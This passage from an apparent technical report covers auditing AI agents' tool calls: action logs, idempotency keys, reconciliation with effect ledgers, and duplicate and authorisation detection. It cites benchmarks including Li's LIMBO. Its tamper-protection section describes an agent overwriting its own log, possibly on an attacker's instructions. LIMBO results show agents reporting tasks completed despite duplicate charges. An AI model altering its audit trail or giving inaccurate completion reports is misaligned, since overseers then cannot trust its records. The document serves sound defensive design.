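Many companies will already have tracing software, so it's natural to ask whether its output can serve as the action log. OpenTelemetry organises traces into spans, each a timed record of one piece of work. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* defines a span for executing a tool, which covers part of the record:

| Part of the record | OpenTelemetry |
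|---|---|
| Tool name and tool-call ID | Recommended |
| Type of error | Required if the call fails |
| Arguments and result | Available, but off by default |
| Start and end times, trace ID | Part of every span |
| Address reached and number of resends | In the conventions for web requests |
| Idempotency key | Only as a captured request header, off by default |
| Operation ID, caller, grant, policy decision, verified environment, effect reference | No field in the tool span |

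Test and production may share an address, so the address may not show which environment a call reached. Developers can add custom fields for whatever is missing, but each company would then choose its own field names.

The conventions may also change. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026. As of 21 August, they still had "Development" status and no official release. The table uses the version published before the move.

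Tracing software has two problems more serious than changing field names. It often keeps only a sample of traces to save money, so a missing span may mean either that the call never happened or that the span was discarded. It also normally exports a span when the work ends, so a crash halfway through a charge can destroy the only record of it. Tracing is therefore a useful supplement to the action log, but the log itself needs a store that keeps a record of every write and saves it before the work ends.

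### Writing the record before the call

Suppose the harness records the INV-204 charge only after it gets the receipt. If it crashes after the service charges the card but before it writes the record, the company has a charge with no record, and the restarted agent has no reason to look for that charge. If the harness writes the record before sending the charge, a crash may leave a record of a charge that never happened. That is much easier to deal with, because the record contains the operation ID and key that the harness needs to look up the charge.

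Each action has to be recorded on disk before the request is sent, because a crash would erase a record held only in memory. Databases have used this principle, known as write-ahead logging, for decades.

Xu built a runtime that works this way. It checks authorisation, reserves a record for the action, marks the record as in flight and only then sends the request. An agent's harness can use four states:

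| State | What it means | After a restart |
|---|---|---|
| Reserved | The harness has saved the operation but hasn't started sending | Check that the grant is still valid, then send |
| In flight | The harness may have sent the request | Look for the effect at the service |
| Completed | A final answer or a lookup has settled the outcome | Return the saved result without sending again |
| Unknown | The available evidence doesn't settle the outcome | Keep checking, retry if the service's guarantees justify it, or ask a person |

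"Reserved" and "in flight" are separate states because the harness must handle them differently after a crash. If the record is still "reserved", no request has left the harness, so the harness can safely send one. This only works if the harness saves the change to "in flight" before it opens the connection.

In Xu's runtime, a repeated request for a completed action returns the earlier outcome without sending anything, and a repeated request for an unfinished one returns "ambiguous". The runtime reports "unknown" when there isn't enough evidence to determine the outcome, but doesn't store it as a state. An agent that may wait days for a person should probably store it, along with the time of the last check, so that staff can list every unresolved charge.

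Each change of state should be a new line in the log, since overwriting the old state would destroy the history. A crash just after the charge on INV-204 would then look like this:

```
10:00:00   log       op-204 reserved, key K-61, charge C-17 500 dollars
10:00:01   log       op-204 in flight, attempt 1
10:00:02   service   card charged, charge ch-88, metadata op-204
10:00:02             the harness crashes before it saves the receipt
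10:05:00             the harness restarts and finds op-204 in flight
10:05:01   log       op-204 completed, lookup found ch-88
```

The company also has to decide what the agent does when it can't write to the log, for instance because the disk is full. Stopping is safer if the action would charge a customer. For a harmless write, such as adding a label to a ticket, the company might prefer to let the agent continue and accept a gap in the log.

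### Matching the log to the effects

The lookup at 10:05:01 is a small example of reconciliation, which means comparing the action log with the effect ledger and explaining every difference. The harness should reconcile individual operations after a crash or timeout. A scheduled job should also compare the two records in full, perhaps once a day.

The job has to compare the log and the ledger in both directions. It takes each operation in the log and counts its effects in the ledger, which finds repeated charges and charges that never happened. To find effects that are missing from the log, it also has to list every effect in the company's account and look for the matching operation.

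| Action log | Effect ledger | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | One effect | The records agree |
| In flight or unknown | One effect | The response was lost, so mark the operation completed |
| In flight or unknown | No effect | The call never ran, or a late commit is still possible |
| Completed | No effect | The log is wrong, or the call went to another environment |
| Any state | Two or more effects | The service repeated the charge |
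| No record | One effect | The call bypassed the log, the log lost a record, or a person or another program made the charge |

The table assumes that each operation should have exactly one effect. It also depends on finding the same identifier in both records, so the harness puts the operation ID in the charge's metadata. Without that ID, the job has to match records by customer, amount and time, and a duplicate charge for one invoice could be mistaken for payment of another.

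Timing causes false alarms too. A charge the harness sent a second ago may not be in the ledger yet, so the job should wait for the service's longest normal delay before it reports a missing effect. An operation logged just before midnight may produce a charge dated the next day, so the job should match records by ID rather than by daily totals.

A service that lets clients look up only one charge at a time supports only half of this procedure. To find unexplained charges, the company needs another list of effects, such as a monthly statement, and it may not notice the charges until that list arrives.

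### Xu's fault-injection study

Xu's November 2026 study is the most direct test so far of whether these records work. Xu deliberately caused ten kinds of fault in the runtime, including invalid permissions, crashes before and after an action took effect, lost responses, failed log writes and tampering. The available actions were adding an alert, creating or updating a ticket, and changing a case's status in a small database. A store separate from the runtime's log counted the effects that took place.

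Two models answered 24 constructed cases in advance, giving 96 responses, and Xu replayed the same responses through every version of the runtime. Xu ran 7,513 trials each on Windows and Linux. On each platform, 4,000 trials had no fault, 2,250 had one fault, 1,075 tested the system with parts removed and 188 tested recovery.

The full system combined permission checks, a saved action log, idempotency keys, reconciliation and protection against tampering. Xu compared it with three simpler versions: one with no effective permission check, one that rejected invalid permissions, and one that also saved permissions and an ordinary log to disk. None of the three reserved actions or suppressed repeats. The main counts were the same on both platforms:

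| Outcome | Full system | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised actions that took effect | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 with no effective permission check |
| Repeated effects after a crash or replay | 0 of 200 | 117 of 200 in each simpler version |
| Effects with no final record in the log | 0 of 170 | 170 of 170 without the "ledger bundle" |
| Successful recoveries | 300 of 300 | 200 of 300 without the "ledger bundle" |
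| Outcomes left ambiguous after a crash | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 without reconciliation |

Xu calls four features of the action log the "ledger bundle": the reservation, the in-flight record, the completion step and the check for repeats before sending. Removing them caused no repeated effects in 300 trials, because the database still honoured the keys, but none of the 170 effects had a final record. Xu removed all four features together, so the results don't show which of them matter most.

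The version that added only the permission check ran as fast as the version without it, but saving permissions and an ordinary log to disk roughly halved the speed. In nine comparisons with the full system, the version with the log produced exactly the same counts as the faster one without it. A log that isn't used to suppress repeats or to reconcile can still help an investigator afterwards, but it didn't prevent any of the faults that Xu measured.

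Xu couldn't confirm that the lost-response faults had occurred in the original trials, so a later supplement repeated them with better checks. Each simpler version repeated effects in 66 of 100 trials and the full system in none. All 66 came from adding alerts or from creating and updating tickets. Moving a case to a new status never repeated, because the database first checked the old status and rejected the second request. A billing service could offer similar protection by accepting a charge only while INV-204 is unpaid, even if it doesn't support keys. (The ticket results overstate the harm, since Xu counted a second identical update as a repeat even when the ticket's contents stayed the same.)

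The full system's protection reduced throughput to about one-seventh of the simplest version's, from 20.57 to 3.00 operations per second on Windows and from 318.81 to 41.94 on Linux. On Windows the median delay rose by about 91 milliseconds, and each action needed about 10 kilobytes more storage. This overhead would hardly matter for an agent that charges a few invoices a minute, but it might for one that makes thousands of small writes. The full system also did not mark an action as completed without saved evidence, so 75 of 100 trials with failed log writes ended unresolved.

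The counts are a poor guide to how often real agents fail. The preprint has a single author and hasn't been peer reviewed, though a later version with more authors has been submitted to a journal. Xu built the runtime, the database and the store that counted effects, and hasn't published the data or code. The thousands of trials reuse the same 24 cases, and the two platforms ran the same inputs, so the Linux results aren't an independent replication. Totals such as 170 of 170 mostly show that the software behaved as its design implies.

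The study also did not test what happens when a model rewords a call after a crash, because Xu's runtime replays fixed model responses. The runtime derives each key from the action's identifier and a digest of its arguments, and a key that depends on the arguments can fail when the model rewords them.

### What tamper protection proves

A log is weak evidence if the agent can edit it. An agent that runs commands on the same machine could overwrite a log file by accident or on an attacker's instructions. Shah and Kathrotia therefore keep the log in a store that the agent can't modify. This also protects the log when the harness restores an earlier checkpoint. If the log were part of the agent's workspace, restoring a 09:55 checkpoint would delete the record of a card charge made at 10:00 without reversing the charge.

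A hash chain makes later changes detectable. For each record, the software computes a digest from the record's contents and the digest of the record before it:

*hᵢ = H(recordᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)*

If someone changes 900 dollars to 500 in record 40, the recomputed digests for that record and every later one will not match the originals. Deleting or moving record 40 also breaks the chain.

However, someone who can rewrite the whole file could recompute every digest, and a plain chain wouldn't reveal this. The usual protection is to compute the digests with a secret key or sign them. Someone could also delete the newest records unnoticed, because the shorter chain is still valid. To detect this, the company can regularly copy the latest digest and the number of records to a separate system.

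Xu's runtime used a chain with a secret key. It detected all 89 confirmed cases of tampering, while a version without this protection detected none, and it raised no false alarms in 1,000 clean trials. Xu notes that it wouldn't stop an attacker who had the key. Shah and Kathrotia's own version took a median of 22 microseconds to process the record of an action, so the hashing itself is unlikely to explain much of the slowdown in Xu's study. (Xu didn't time the parts separately.)

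An intact chain is evidence that nobody has altered the records since the software wrote them, but the records may still be wrong or incomplete. The chain stays intact if the harness writes "production" for a call that reached the test copy, or if a call bypasses the log. Reconciliation can expose some of these errors because it uses the service's records, which the harness didn't write.

### Sensitive data and legal duties

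An action log can easily become a second copy of the company's most sensitive data. OpenTelemetry's tool span omits arguments and results by default because they may contain sensitive information. For production systems, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the text of prompts and responses separately and putting a reference to it on the span, so that the company can restrict access to the text.

If the log left out all arguments, it couldn't be used to find the 900-dollar charge. A reasonable compromise is to log only the few fields that the checks need and store the rest elsewhere. Shah and Kathrotia suggest replacing fixed identifiers with keyed hashes, which are digests that only someone with a secret key can compute. With an ordinary hash, an attacker could hash every possible customer number and look for matches. The company can still use keyed hashes to find two charges to C-17, but not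 to check whether an amount is above 500 dollars, so the amount has to stay readable. The log should refer to the credential by name and never contain the credential itself.

Separate storage also helps if the company later has to delete personal data. Erasing a customer's details from inside a chained record would break the chain, but if the record holds only a keyed hash and a reference, the company can delete the details and the chain remains valid.

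Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires systems classified as high-risk to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require the companies that provide or deploy these systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other applicable law provides otherwise. The July 2026 National Law Review article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* reported that an amendment had moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. These rules would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants but not one that only charges invoices.

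## Detecting repeated calls and repeated effects

A detector has to find repeated calls in the action log and count effects, such as charges, in the service's ledger, because either can repeat without the other.

### Grouping attempts and counting effects

The detector first groups attempts by operation ID. This misses a repeat if the harness gave a reworded call a new ID. A second pass should look for separate operations with the same tool, customer, invoice and environment. These are only possible repeats, since a customer can owe two similar charges.

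Next, the detector compares the keys and the normalised arguments within each group:

| Key | Arguments | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | A protected retry, if the service still has the key |
| Same | Different | A changed request under an old key, which the service should reject |
| Different or missing | Same | An unprotected retry or an intended repetition |
| Different or missing | Different, but for the same invoice | A reworded retry or a new charge |

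The detector then counts the effects of each operation in the ledger and compares the count with the number that the user wanted:

*excess effects = max(0, effects found − effects intended)*

The count should include effects that someone later reversed. Li includes them because a double charge still happened even if it was refunded. A detector that checked only the customer's final balance would miss it. Batches need a separate count for each item. In one fault Li describes, a request to insert several database rows times out after inserting the first half, so resending the whole batch duplicates those rows.

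Other effects can include the operation ID, as a charge does in its metadata. For example, an email can include it in the Message-ID header, and a code change can include it in the description.

Finally, the detector sorts each repeat into one of five groups:

| Result | In the action log | In the effect ledger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless replay | Several attempts under one valid key | The intended number of effects |
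| Unprotected retry, no second effect | Several attempts, with a missing or changed key | No more than the intended number |
| Duplicate effect | One or more attempts | More than the intended number |
| Intended repetition | Separate operations that the user asked for | The intended number for each |
| Unresolved | An attempt with an unknown outcome | A count that may still rise |

It's worth reporting unprotected retries even though they did no damage, because the same missing key could cause a second charge next time.

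### Six calls about one invoice

Suppose that C-17 pays INV-204 in two instalments of 500 dollars, due on Monday and Friday. The harness gives them the operation IDs op-204 and op-205, but it lets the model supply the keys. On Monday afternoon the harness restarts the agent from a checkpoint that predates the first charge. All six calls have the same normalised arguments, because the billing tool has no field for an instalment number. The detector runs on Friday at 10:06:

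| Row | Sent | Operation | Key | Answer | New charge in the ledger | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Monday 10:00 | op-204 | K-61 | None | ch-88 | First attempt |
| 2 | Monday 10:01 | op-204 | K-61 | Receipt for ch-88 | None | Harmless replay |
| 3 | Monday 14:00 | op-204 | None | Error 500 | None | Unprotected retry, no second effect |
| 4 | Monday 14:01 | op-204 | K-62 | Receipt for ch-91 | ch-91 | Duplicate effect |
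| 5 | Friday 10:00 | op-205 | K-70 | Receipt for ch-97 | ch-97 | Intended repetition |
| 6 | Friday 10:05 | op-205 | None | None | None yet | Unresolved |

The first instalment should have one charge but has two, so one is an excess effect. The second instalment has one charge so far. If row 6 produces another, the detector should reclassify that row as a duplicate effect. If the service confirms that the request ended without charging the card, the detector should classify row 6 as an unprotected retry with no second effect. Row 3's classification is already final, assuming that no charge takes four days to reach the ledger.

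A simpler detector that flagged every call that repeated an earlier call's tool and arguments would flag rows 2 to 6, although only row 4 is a confirmed duplicate. False alarms could far outnumber real ones. If a company made 300 intended repeat charges a month and 15 accidental ones, matching on arguments alone would produce 315 alerts, 95% of them false.

The problem also affects research benchmarks such as *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which tests how agents recover from faults. *UndoBench* treats identical calls within one task as one action and counts every effect after the first as a duplicate. Under that rule, C-17's second instalment would count as an error. Li's grader instead compares the number of times each effect occurs with the number the task requires. A company can do the same by saving the intended number when it accepts the task. That number should come from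 a source outside the model, such as an instalment schedule or a second invoice, because an agent that has lost track of the first charge may mistakenly describe the second as intended.

### Late commits and redelivery

Two kinds of fault are especially hard for an agent to notice. In a late commit, the original request is still running when the agent checks for it. Suppose INV-204 is a single charge again, and the billing service doesn't accept keys:

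```
10:00:00   harness   sends attempt 1
10:00:30   harness   stops waiting, outcome unknown
10:00:35   agent     looks up INV-204 and finds no charge
10:00:40   harness   sends attempt 2
10:00:41   service   runs attempt 2: charge ch-88
10:00:45   agent     looks up INV-204 and finds one charge
10:00:50   agent     reports that C-17 has paid
10:01:30   service   runs attempt 1: charge ch-89
```

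Both lookups return accurate results, and the agent checks before and after its retry. Li recorded a run almost exactly like this. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, tried to publish a LinkedIn post and got a timeout. It listed the recent posts, didn't find its own, published again, listed the posts once more and reported the task as completed. The original post appeared 90 seconds after the agent sent it.

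A count at the end of the task is therefore provisional, and the detector should count again after the service's longest known delay.

Redelivery can happen because many message queues promise to deliver each request at least once. The queue keeps a request until the recipient confirms it, and sends it again if the confirmation goes missing:

```
10:00:00   harness   sends attempt 1
10:00:01   queue     delivers the request to the service
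10:00:02   service   charges the card (ch-88) and returns a receipt
10:00:02   network   loses the service's confirmation to the queue
10:00:12   queue     delivers the same request again
10:00:13   service   charges the card again (ch-89)
```

If a charge request is duplicated after the harness sends it, the agent still gets a normal receipt and has no reason to check for a second charge. The action log shows one completed attempt, so a search for repeated calls finds nothing. An idempotency key prevents the second charge only if the harness attached it to the original request, because both copies then carry it. Without a key, the detector can find the duplicate only by counting the effects of every operation, including those with no errors or retries.

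### Why checking first can't rule out a late commit

Li proves that checking more carefully before retrying is not a general remedy for late commits. The proof considers a write that has timed out, isn't idempotent and accepts no key. It compares the case where the request never runs with the case where it runs after a delay *δ*.

Suppose a policy chooses the agent's next step from what the agent has observed, and always finishes the task within a time *T* when the original request never runs. When the request never runs, the agent can finish the task only by sending it again, so an agent following this policy must resend the request within *T*.

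Now suppose the original request is only slow, and its delay is longer than *T* plus the lag before lookups show new effects. Until the retry, every lookup comes back empty, just as it would if the request never ran. The policy has the same observations in both cases, so it sends the request again. The original then runs as well, and the customer pays twice.

For example, if a policy always finishes within 10 minutes and lookups lag by 2 minutes, it will cause a duplicate whenever the original request takes more than 12 minutes. A hundred lookups in those 10 minutes wouldn't help, because they would all come back empty.

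There are a few ways around this result. If the service guarantees that no request runs more than *Δ* seconds after the timeout, the agent can wait for *Δ* plus the lookup lag and then check. With a *Δ* of 90 seconds and a lag of 120 seconds, that wait is three and a half minutes. The agent could also hand the task to a person when the outcome is unclear, though it would then not always finish the task itself. A status lookup that reports requests still in progress would also help, because the agent could then tell the two worlds apart.

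Li also shows that a key solves the problem without waiting. If every copy of the request carries the same key and the service acts on each key at most once, the effect can't happen twice. If the agent keeps resending until it gets an acknowledgement, the effect happens at least once. Like most guarantees that rely on keys, this one fails once the service deletes the key.

### The LIMBO benchmark

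The proof shows that late commits can cause duplicates, but not how often agents cause them. Li measured this with LIMBO, a benchmark covering 25,930 episodes and nine models from five companies. The agents worked on ordinary business tasks, such as billing two or three customers and emailing the finance team, or releasing software to staging and then to production. The benchmark injected one of twelve kinds of fault at a chosen write and graded each episode against the ledger.

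In seven of the twelve kinds of fault, the write either never ran or only partly ran. They include timeouts before execution, rate limits, outages and interrupted batches. Agents rarely caused duplicates when the write had clearly failed (0.4% of episodes) or when it had timed out or returned error 500 without running (0.6%). The results were very different for some of the faults in which the write did run. These are the pooled rates for the six strongest models:

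| Fault | What the agent saw | What happened | Episodes with a duplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost acknowledgement | Timeout | The write had already run | 0.5% |
| Misleading error | Error 500 | The write had already run | 8% |
| Late commit | Timeout | The write ran 90 seconds after sending | 56% |
| Redelivery | Success | The write ran twice | 74% |

The strongest models nearly always checked whether the first call had taken effect before retrying, which is enough to handle a lost acknowledgement. Two weaker models, GPT-5.4 mini and MAI-Code 1.1 Flash, caused duplicates in 18% of episodes with a lost acknowledgement and in 47% of those with a misleading error.

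The 74% rate for redelivery is probably due more to the sandbox than to the models. It was 74% or 75% for all six models, as we would expect if it depended mainly on how many of the chosen writes accepted a key or were idempotent. A company whose services all accept keys would presumably have a much lower rate, and one that mostly sends emails might have a higher one.

Models did differ on late commits, from 25% for GPT-6 Astra to 72% for Grok 4.7. In one recorded run, Astra looked for the missing post, asked the simulated operator for help and avoided a duplicate. When agents did not send the write again, duplicates occurred in only 1% of 84 episodes.

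All 123 agents that waited at least a minute before retrying caused a duplicate, compared with 69% of the 297 that resent within a minute. Nearly all of those that waited longer were using a lookup with a documented lag, and they measured the lag from the moment of the error. If the lookup lags by 120 seconds and the write runs 90 seconds after the agent sends it, the effect becomes visible at 210 seconds. An agent that gets a timeout at 30 seconds and waits another 120 will look at 150 seconds and find nothing.

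A lookup can therefore give false reassurance. In faults other than redelivery where the write ran at least partly, the strongest models duplicated 28% of non-idempotent writes that had an up-to-date lookup and 31% of those with a delayed one. They duplicated only 13% of those with no lookup, because they asked the operator about 87% of them.

Li's instructions also made the agents more careful than they might be in practice. Each task ended with a sentence asking for every action to happen exactly once. When Li removed that sentence for six models, the duplicate rate rose from 12% to 22% on faults that a lookup could resolve, and from 58% to 71% on late commits. On a smaller set of episodes, removing all mention of lookup delays from the tool descriptions raised the rate from 22% to 34%.

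The largest improvement came when Li changed the services to accept a key on every non-idempotent write, and changed nothing else. Agents attached a key in 98% of episodes, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. Late-commit duplicates fell from 61% to 9% and redelivery duplicates from 74% to 7%. Late-commit retries that reused the original key caused no duplicates, so the remaining late-commit duplicates came from agents that omitted or changed the key. Li added this comparison, which covered four models, after registering the study's plan.

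### Waiting and automatic retries

Many companies can't add keys to the services they use, so waiting is a natural alternative. Li tested a harness that held back a retry until a set time after the original request, checked for the effect and let the retry through only if it found nothing. In one version the original request always ran after 90 seconds. In the other, the delay varied from 40 seconds to two hours. The table gives the share of episodes that finished the task without a duplicate:

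| Policy | 90-second delay | Variable delay | Average time per episode, variable delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent decides for itself | 39% | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 1 minute | 43% | 42% | 2.9 minutes |
| Wait 2 minutes | 99% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Wait 5 minutes | 99% | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes | Not tested | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour | Not tested | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
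| Keys on every write, attached by the harness | 93% | 94% | 1.5 minutes |

Waiting two minutes did better than keys when the delay was fixed, so it's a good remedy if the service guarantees a short maximum delay. But when delays vary, the wait has to be much longer. Even an hour's wait left 16% of episodes with a duplicate, because some requests took longer than that. The percentages depend on the range of delays that Li chose, and a real billing service might rarely take more than a few seconds. A company could measure its own delays from the times in its action log and effect ledger, though future delays could be longer.

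Automatic retries cause more duplicates. Li added a layer that resent requests up to three times after timeouts and server errors, as many client libraries do by default. The share of episodes that finished without a duplicate fell from 72% to 50%. After a lost acknowledgement, the layer resent the write before the model could check whether it had already gone through, which removed the stronger models' main advantage. Automatic retries are fine for reads and for writes that carry a fixed key, but this result is another reason to turn them off for other writes.

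### Why the agent's report can't serve as a detector

In LIMBO, the agent reported completion in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, but these reports weren't necessarily dishonest. After a redelivery, the agent has seen only a success, and after a late commit, the second effect may not exist until the agent has finished.

A report of "completed" is also weak evidence that no duplicate occurred, because the strongest models finished nearly all of Li's tasks whether or not they caused one. A more sensitive rule would raise an alert whenever the agent reported less than full completion or listed an operation as uncertain. It would still have caught only about 20% of the episodes with a duplicate.

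An agent's stated uncertainty is still a good reason to check the ledger sooner, but skipping the check when the agent expresses none would be a mistake.

### Other tests of retries and deduplication

Mansoor and colleagues found that checking before a retry reduced duplicates. They tested one model, Google's Gemini Flash-Lite, on two simulated tasks. The agent activated a customer's account and sent a single welcome message in one task, and recorded an invoice in the other. They ran 300 episodes at three fault levels, half with a plain agent and half with a wrapper that checked the result and attached keys. At the highest fault level, the wrapper cut the share of episodes with duplicates from 72% to 20% on the customer task and from 76% to 20% on the invoice task.

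However, Mansoor and colleagues instructed the plain agent to retry without checking and to leave out keys. Their comparison therefore shows that checking is better than deliberately not checking, but not how much a wrapper would help an agent that already checks. Li tested a similar wrapper and found little benefit for strong models. With or without the wrapper, Claude Opus 5.5 finished 77% of episodes without a duplicate, while the share for the weaker MAI-Code rose from 59% to 62% with it. Mansoor and colleagues also describe their reduction in duplicates as statistically significant in every setting, but their table shows p-values just above the usual 5% threshold in two of the six.

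In their invoice results at the highest fault level, the plain agent left the invoice in the correct final state in 96% of runs, even though 76% of runs contained a repeated write. A detector that only checked whether INV-204 was marked as paid would have missed nearly all the runs with repeated writes.

In a separate test with only the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues compared checking alone with checking followed by a retry. Checking alone did slightly better, with duplicates in about 20% of runs compared with 28%, and success in about 80% compared with 72%. The difference is small for a study of this size, but each retry does create another opportunity for a fault.

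Sah and colleagues provide stronger evidence for deduplication by the service. Their main study ran two small Llama models on twelve workflows. In every run with a fault, the write took effect but its acknowledgement never arrived. Resending after any error caused duplicates in 53% of 960 trials. Attaching keys reduced this only to 45%, because just three of the twelve services used them to remove duplicates.

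They then made all twelve services deduplicate requests and ran the workflows with two newer models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2. The 960 trials produced no duplicates. Of the tasks that the agents could complete without a fault, the share they also completed when a fault occurred rose from 33% to 97%. Of the 21 remaining failures, 17 came from errors before the model made any tool call. In the other four, the service suppressed a repeat, but the model then failed to continue the task.

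The zero is partly a result of the test's design. The simulated services kept their keys for the whole trial. Each key was derived from the task and the call's arguments, so a reworded retry would have received a new key. A different test interrupted four workflows halfway through a change. Attaching a key to each call produced no successful recoveries in 315 attempts, because the agent had to repair a half-finished change rather than avoid a repeated one.

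In a later analysis, Sah and colleagues tested a policy of checking before any retry, and it recovered from every lost acknowledgement in the eleven workflows that agents could complete normally. In seven of these workflows, checking couldn't show whether the write had taken effect, so the write was not retried. Not retrying is always the right choice if every write has already taken effect, but it leaves the task unfinished if the write never ran.

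A fairer test includes both cases where the action took place and cases where it didn't. According to Li, *Did It Happen?* (Sun, 2026) did this by giving agents identical timeouts in pairs of cases, one of each kind. It tested five models using 81 templates for software tasks. The models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a status lookup or a stable key. The strongest models did much better on lost acknowledgements in LIMBO, perhaps because the two studies chose different models and because LIMBO's agents had both lookups and an instruction to act exactly once. Sun's study left out delayed lookups and partly completed writes.

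### Model, harness or tool contract

Researchers disagree about whether protection against duplicates should come mainly from a better model, harness or tool contract (a service's guarantees about keys, delays and lookups).

The case for better models is strongest for faults where a lookup can reveal what happened. For these faults, differences between models accounted for 53% of the explained variation in duplicates in Li's analysis. Stronger models check before they retry, which requires no changes to any service. But even a perfect model can't remove a duplicate caused by redelivery, and when a commit is late, it can only wait or ask for help.

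On late commits and redelivery, the tool contract accounted for 81% of the explained variation and the model for 8%. These percentages depend on the mix of writes and faults in the benchmark. If every service had accepted keys, the contract's share would have been close to zero because the services would not have differed in this respect. The 8% also seems to understate the model's importance for late commits, where the models ranged from 25% to 72%. It pools late commits with redeliveries, on which all the models did about equally badly. The experiment that added keys to every write is more convincing because it changed only the contract and most of the duplicates disappeared.

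The three commercial harnesses tested handled the problem in much the same way, so the harness appeared to matter least. They caused duplicates in 27% to 30% of episodes, compared with 26% for a minimal program running the same models. But a harness that retries automatically causes many duplicates, and one that attaches keys prevents some. With keys available on every write, adding a harness that attaches them reduced redelivery duplicates from 7% to zero.

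A harness can't prevent every duplicate on its own. Li simulated an ideal one that tracked every request still in progress and blocked unnecessary retries. It finished only 87% of episodes without a duplicate, and nearly all its failures were redeliveries to services that didn't accept keys. The same proof applies if a company puts its own deduplicating program in front of such a service. That program would stop the agent from sending a charge twice, but after a timeout the program itself would have to decide whether to resend the charge.

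The evidence favours the tool contract as the main protection, with the harness responsible for using it properly. A company choosing between two billing services should weigh heavily whether each accepts idempotency keys. If it can't choose, it needs a capable model, a harness that doesn't resend writes blindly, and a detector that counts effects.

### What an alert should trigger

The right response depends on whether the operation still needs to happen and on what the service guarantees:

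| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| Unknown outcome, and the service still holds the original key | Retry with the same key and the saved body |
| Unknown outcome, no key, and a published maximum delay | Wait for the maximum delay plus the lookup lag, then read back, and retry only if there is no effect |
| Unknown outcome, no key and no maximum delay | Read back; if there is no effect, ask a person |
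| Unprotected retry, no second effect so far | Count again later and find out why the key was missing |
| Duplicate effect | Block further attempts and ask a person to reverse the extra effect |
| Harmless replay or intended repetition | Record it without raising an alert |

A read-back that finds the effect is much more informative than one that doesn't. If the read-back returns a charge with the right operation ID, the harness can mark the operation as completed. An empty result alone doesn't meet the condition Liu and colleagues set for retrying without a valid key.

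Row 6 of the INV-204 log is an exception to the table. Its outcome is unknown, but the second instalment has already been charged, so no retry is needed. The detector should keep checking for an extra charge until the service confirms that the request has ended. More generally, it should check whether the operation is already complete before suggesting a retry.

A person should normally approve the reversal of a duplicate. An agent that has lost track of which charge came first might refund both or refund the wrong instalment. The person also needs better information than the agent had, such as a final status from the billing company, because repeating the same delayed lookup may be just as misleading. Li's simulated operator could see the true outcome of every failed write and replied after 15 simulated minutes, except in one test where the operator never answered. Those conditions are probably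 optimistic for a billing department outside business hours.

The harness should be stricter about irreversible actions, such as sending emails. Li found no sign that agents made this distinction themselves. They repeated irreversible writes without checking in 9.6% of episodes and reversible ones in 6.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The wording of an alert that the harness passes to the model can affect the model's behaviour. In one version of Li's harness, the model received a message that the harness would verify the outcome before allowing an identical retry. On late commits, GPT-6 Sol then asked for human help in 3% of episodes instead of 12%, and its duplicates rose from 50% to 71%, because the check couldn't detect requests that were still running. It is safer to tell the model that the outcome is unknown and leave out any promise to resolve it.

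## Detecting unauthorised calls

The detector also has to compare each call with the permission granted for it, because counting charges doesn't establish whether anyone permitted them. Checking for a valid credential isn't enough because, as Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent may hold a valid token and still lack the authority for a particular request.

### Comparing a call with its grant

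Suppose a clerk approves the INV-204 charge on Monday morning, and the permission system stores this grant:

```
grant       G-12
caller      accounts agent, acting for the clerk
tool        create_charge
arguments   C-17, exactly 50,000 cents, USD, INV-204
target      the card on file for C-17
lifetime    Monday 09:00 to 17:00
uses        1
```

The detector then makes six comparisons for each charge in the action log:

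1. The caller must be the agent that the grant names, acting for the same person. The harness should take this from the login, since a model could write any name.
2. The tool must be the one that the grant names.
3. The normalised arguments must match. "Exactly 500 dollars" and "up to 500 dollars" are different permissions, so the grant has to record which one the clerk gave.
4. The target must be the same. An argument is only a name, and the name may come to refer to something else. If someone merges two customer records after the approval, "C-17" might lead to a different card.
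5. The call must fall within the grant's lifetime.
6. The grant must have a use left.

The first four comparisons need little more than the call and the grant. The fifth needs a reliable time, and the sixth needs the history of every other operation under the grant, so it makes sense to leave them until last. Here is how G-12 applies to five calls:

| Call in the action log | Result |
|---|---|
| Charge C-17 900 dollars for INV-204 | Fails on the arguments (amount) |
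| Charge C-18 500 dollars for INV-204 | Fails on the arguments (customer) |
| Charge C-17 500 dollars for INV-204 at 17:20 | Fails on the lifetime |
| Charge C-17 500 dollars for INV-204 as a new operation, after op-204 has succeeded | Fails on the uses left |
| Retry op-204 at 10:01, after a timeout | Passes |

The retry passes because the detector counts one use per operation, however many attempts the operation takes. If it subtracted a use for every attempt, it would report ordinary retries as unauthorised. If the outcome of op-204 is unknown, the use should remain counted until someone confirms that the first attempt ended without charging the card.

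The harness can make the same comparisons before it sends a call, as Xu's runtime did. They are still worth repeating later with the permission system's own copy of the grants, because the harness may have used an outdated copy.

All six comparisons have to use the same grant. Suppose G-12 has expired, but a live grant, G-15, allows a 900-dollar charge to another customer, C-31. A careless detector might look for any grant that names C-17, any grant that allows 900 dollars and any grant that is still live. It would find all three, and would pass a 900-dollar charge to C-17 that nobody approved. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gives a rule that avoids this error. In simplified form:

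*authorised(call) = there is one grant g such that the call passes every check against g*

The rule also prevents some false alarms. If G-12 has expired but a second live grant covers exactly the same charge, the charge is authorised.

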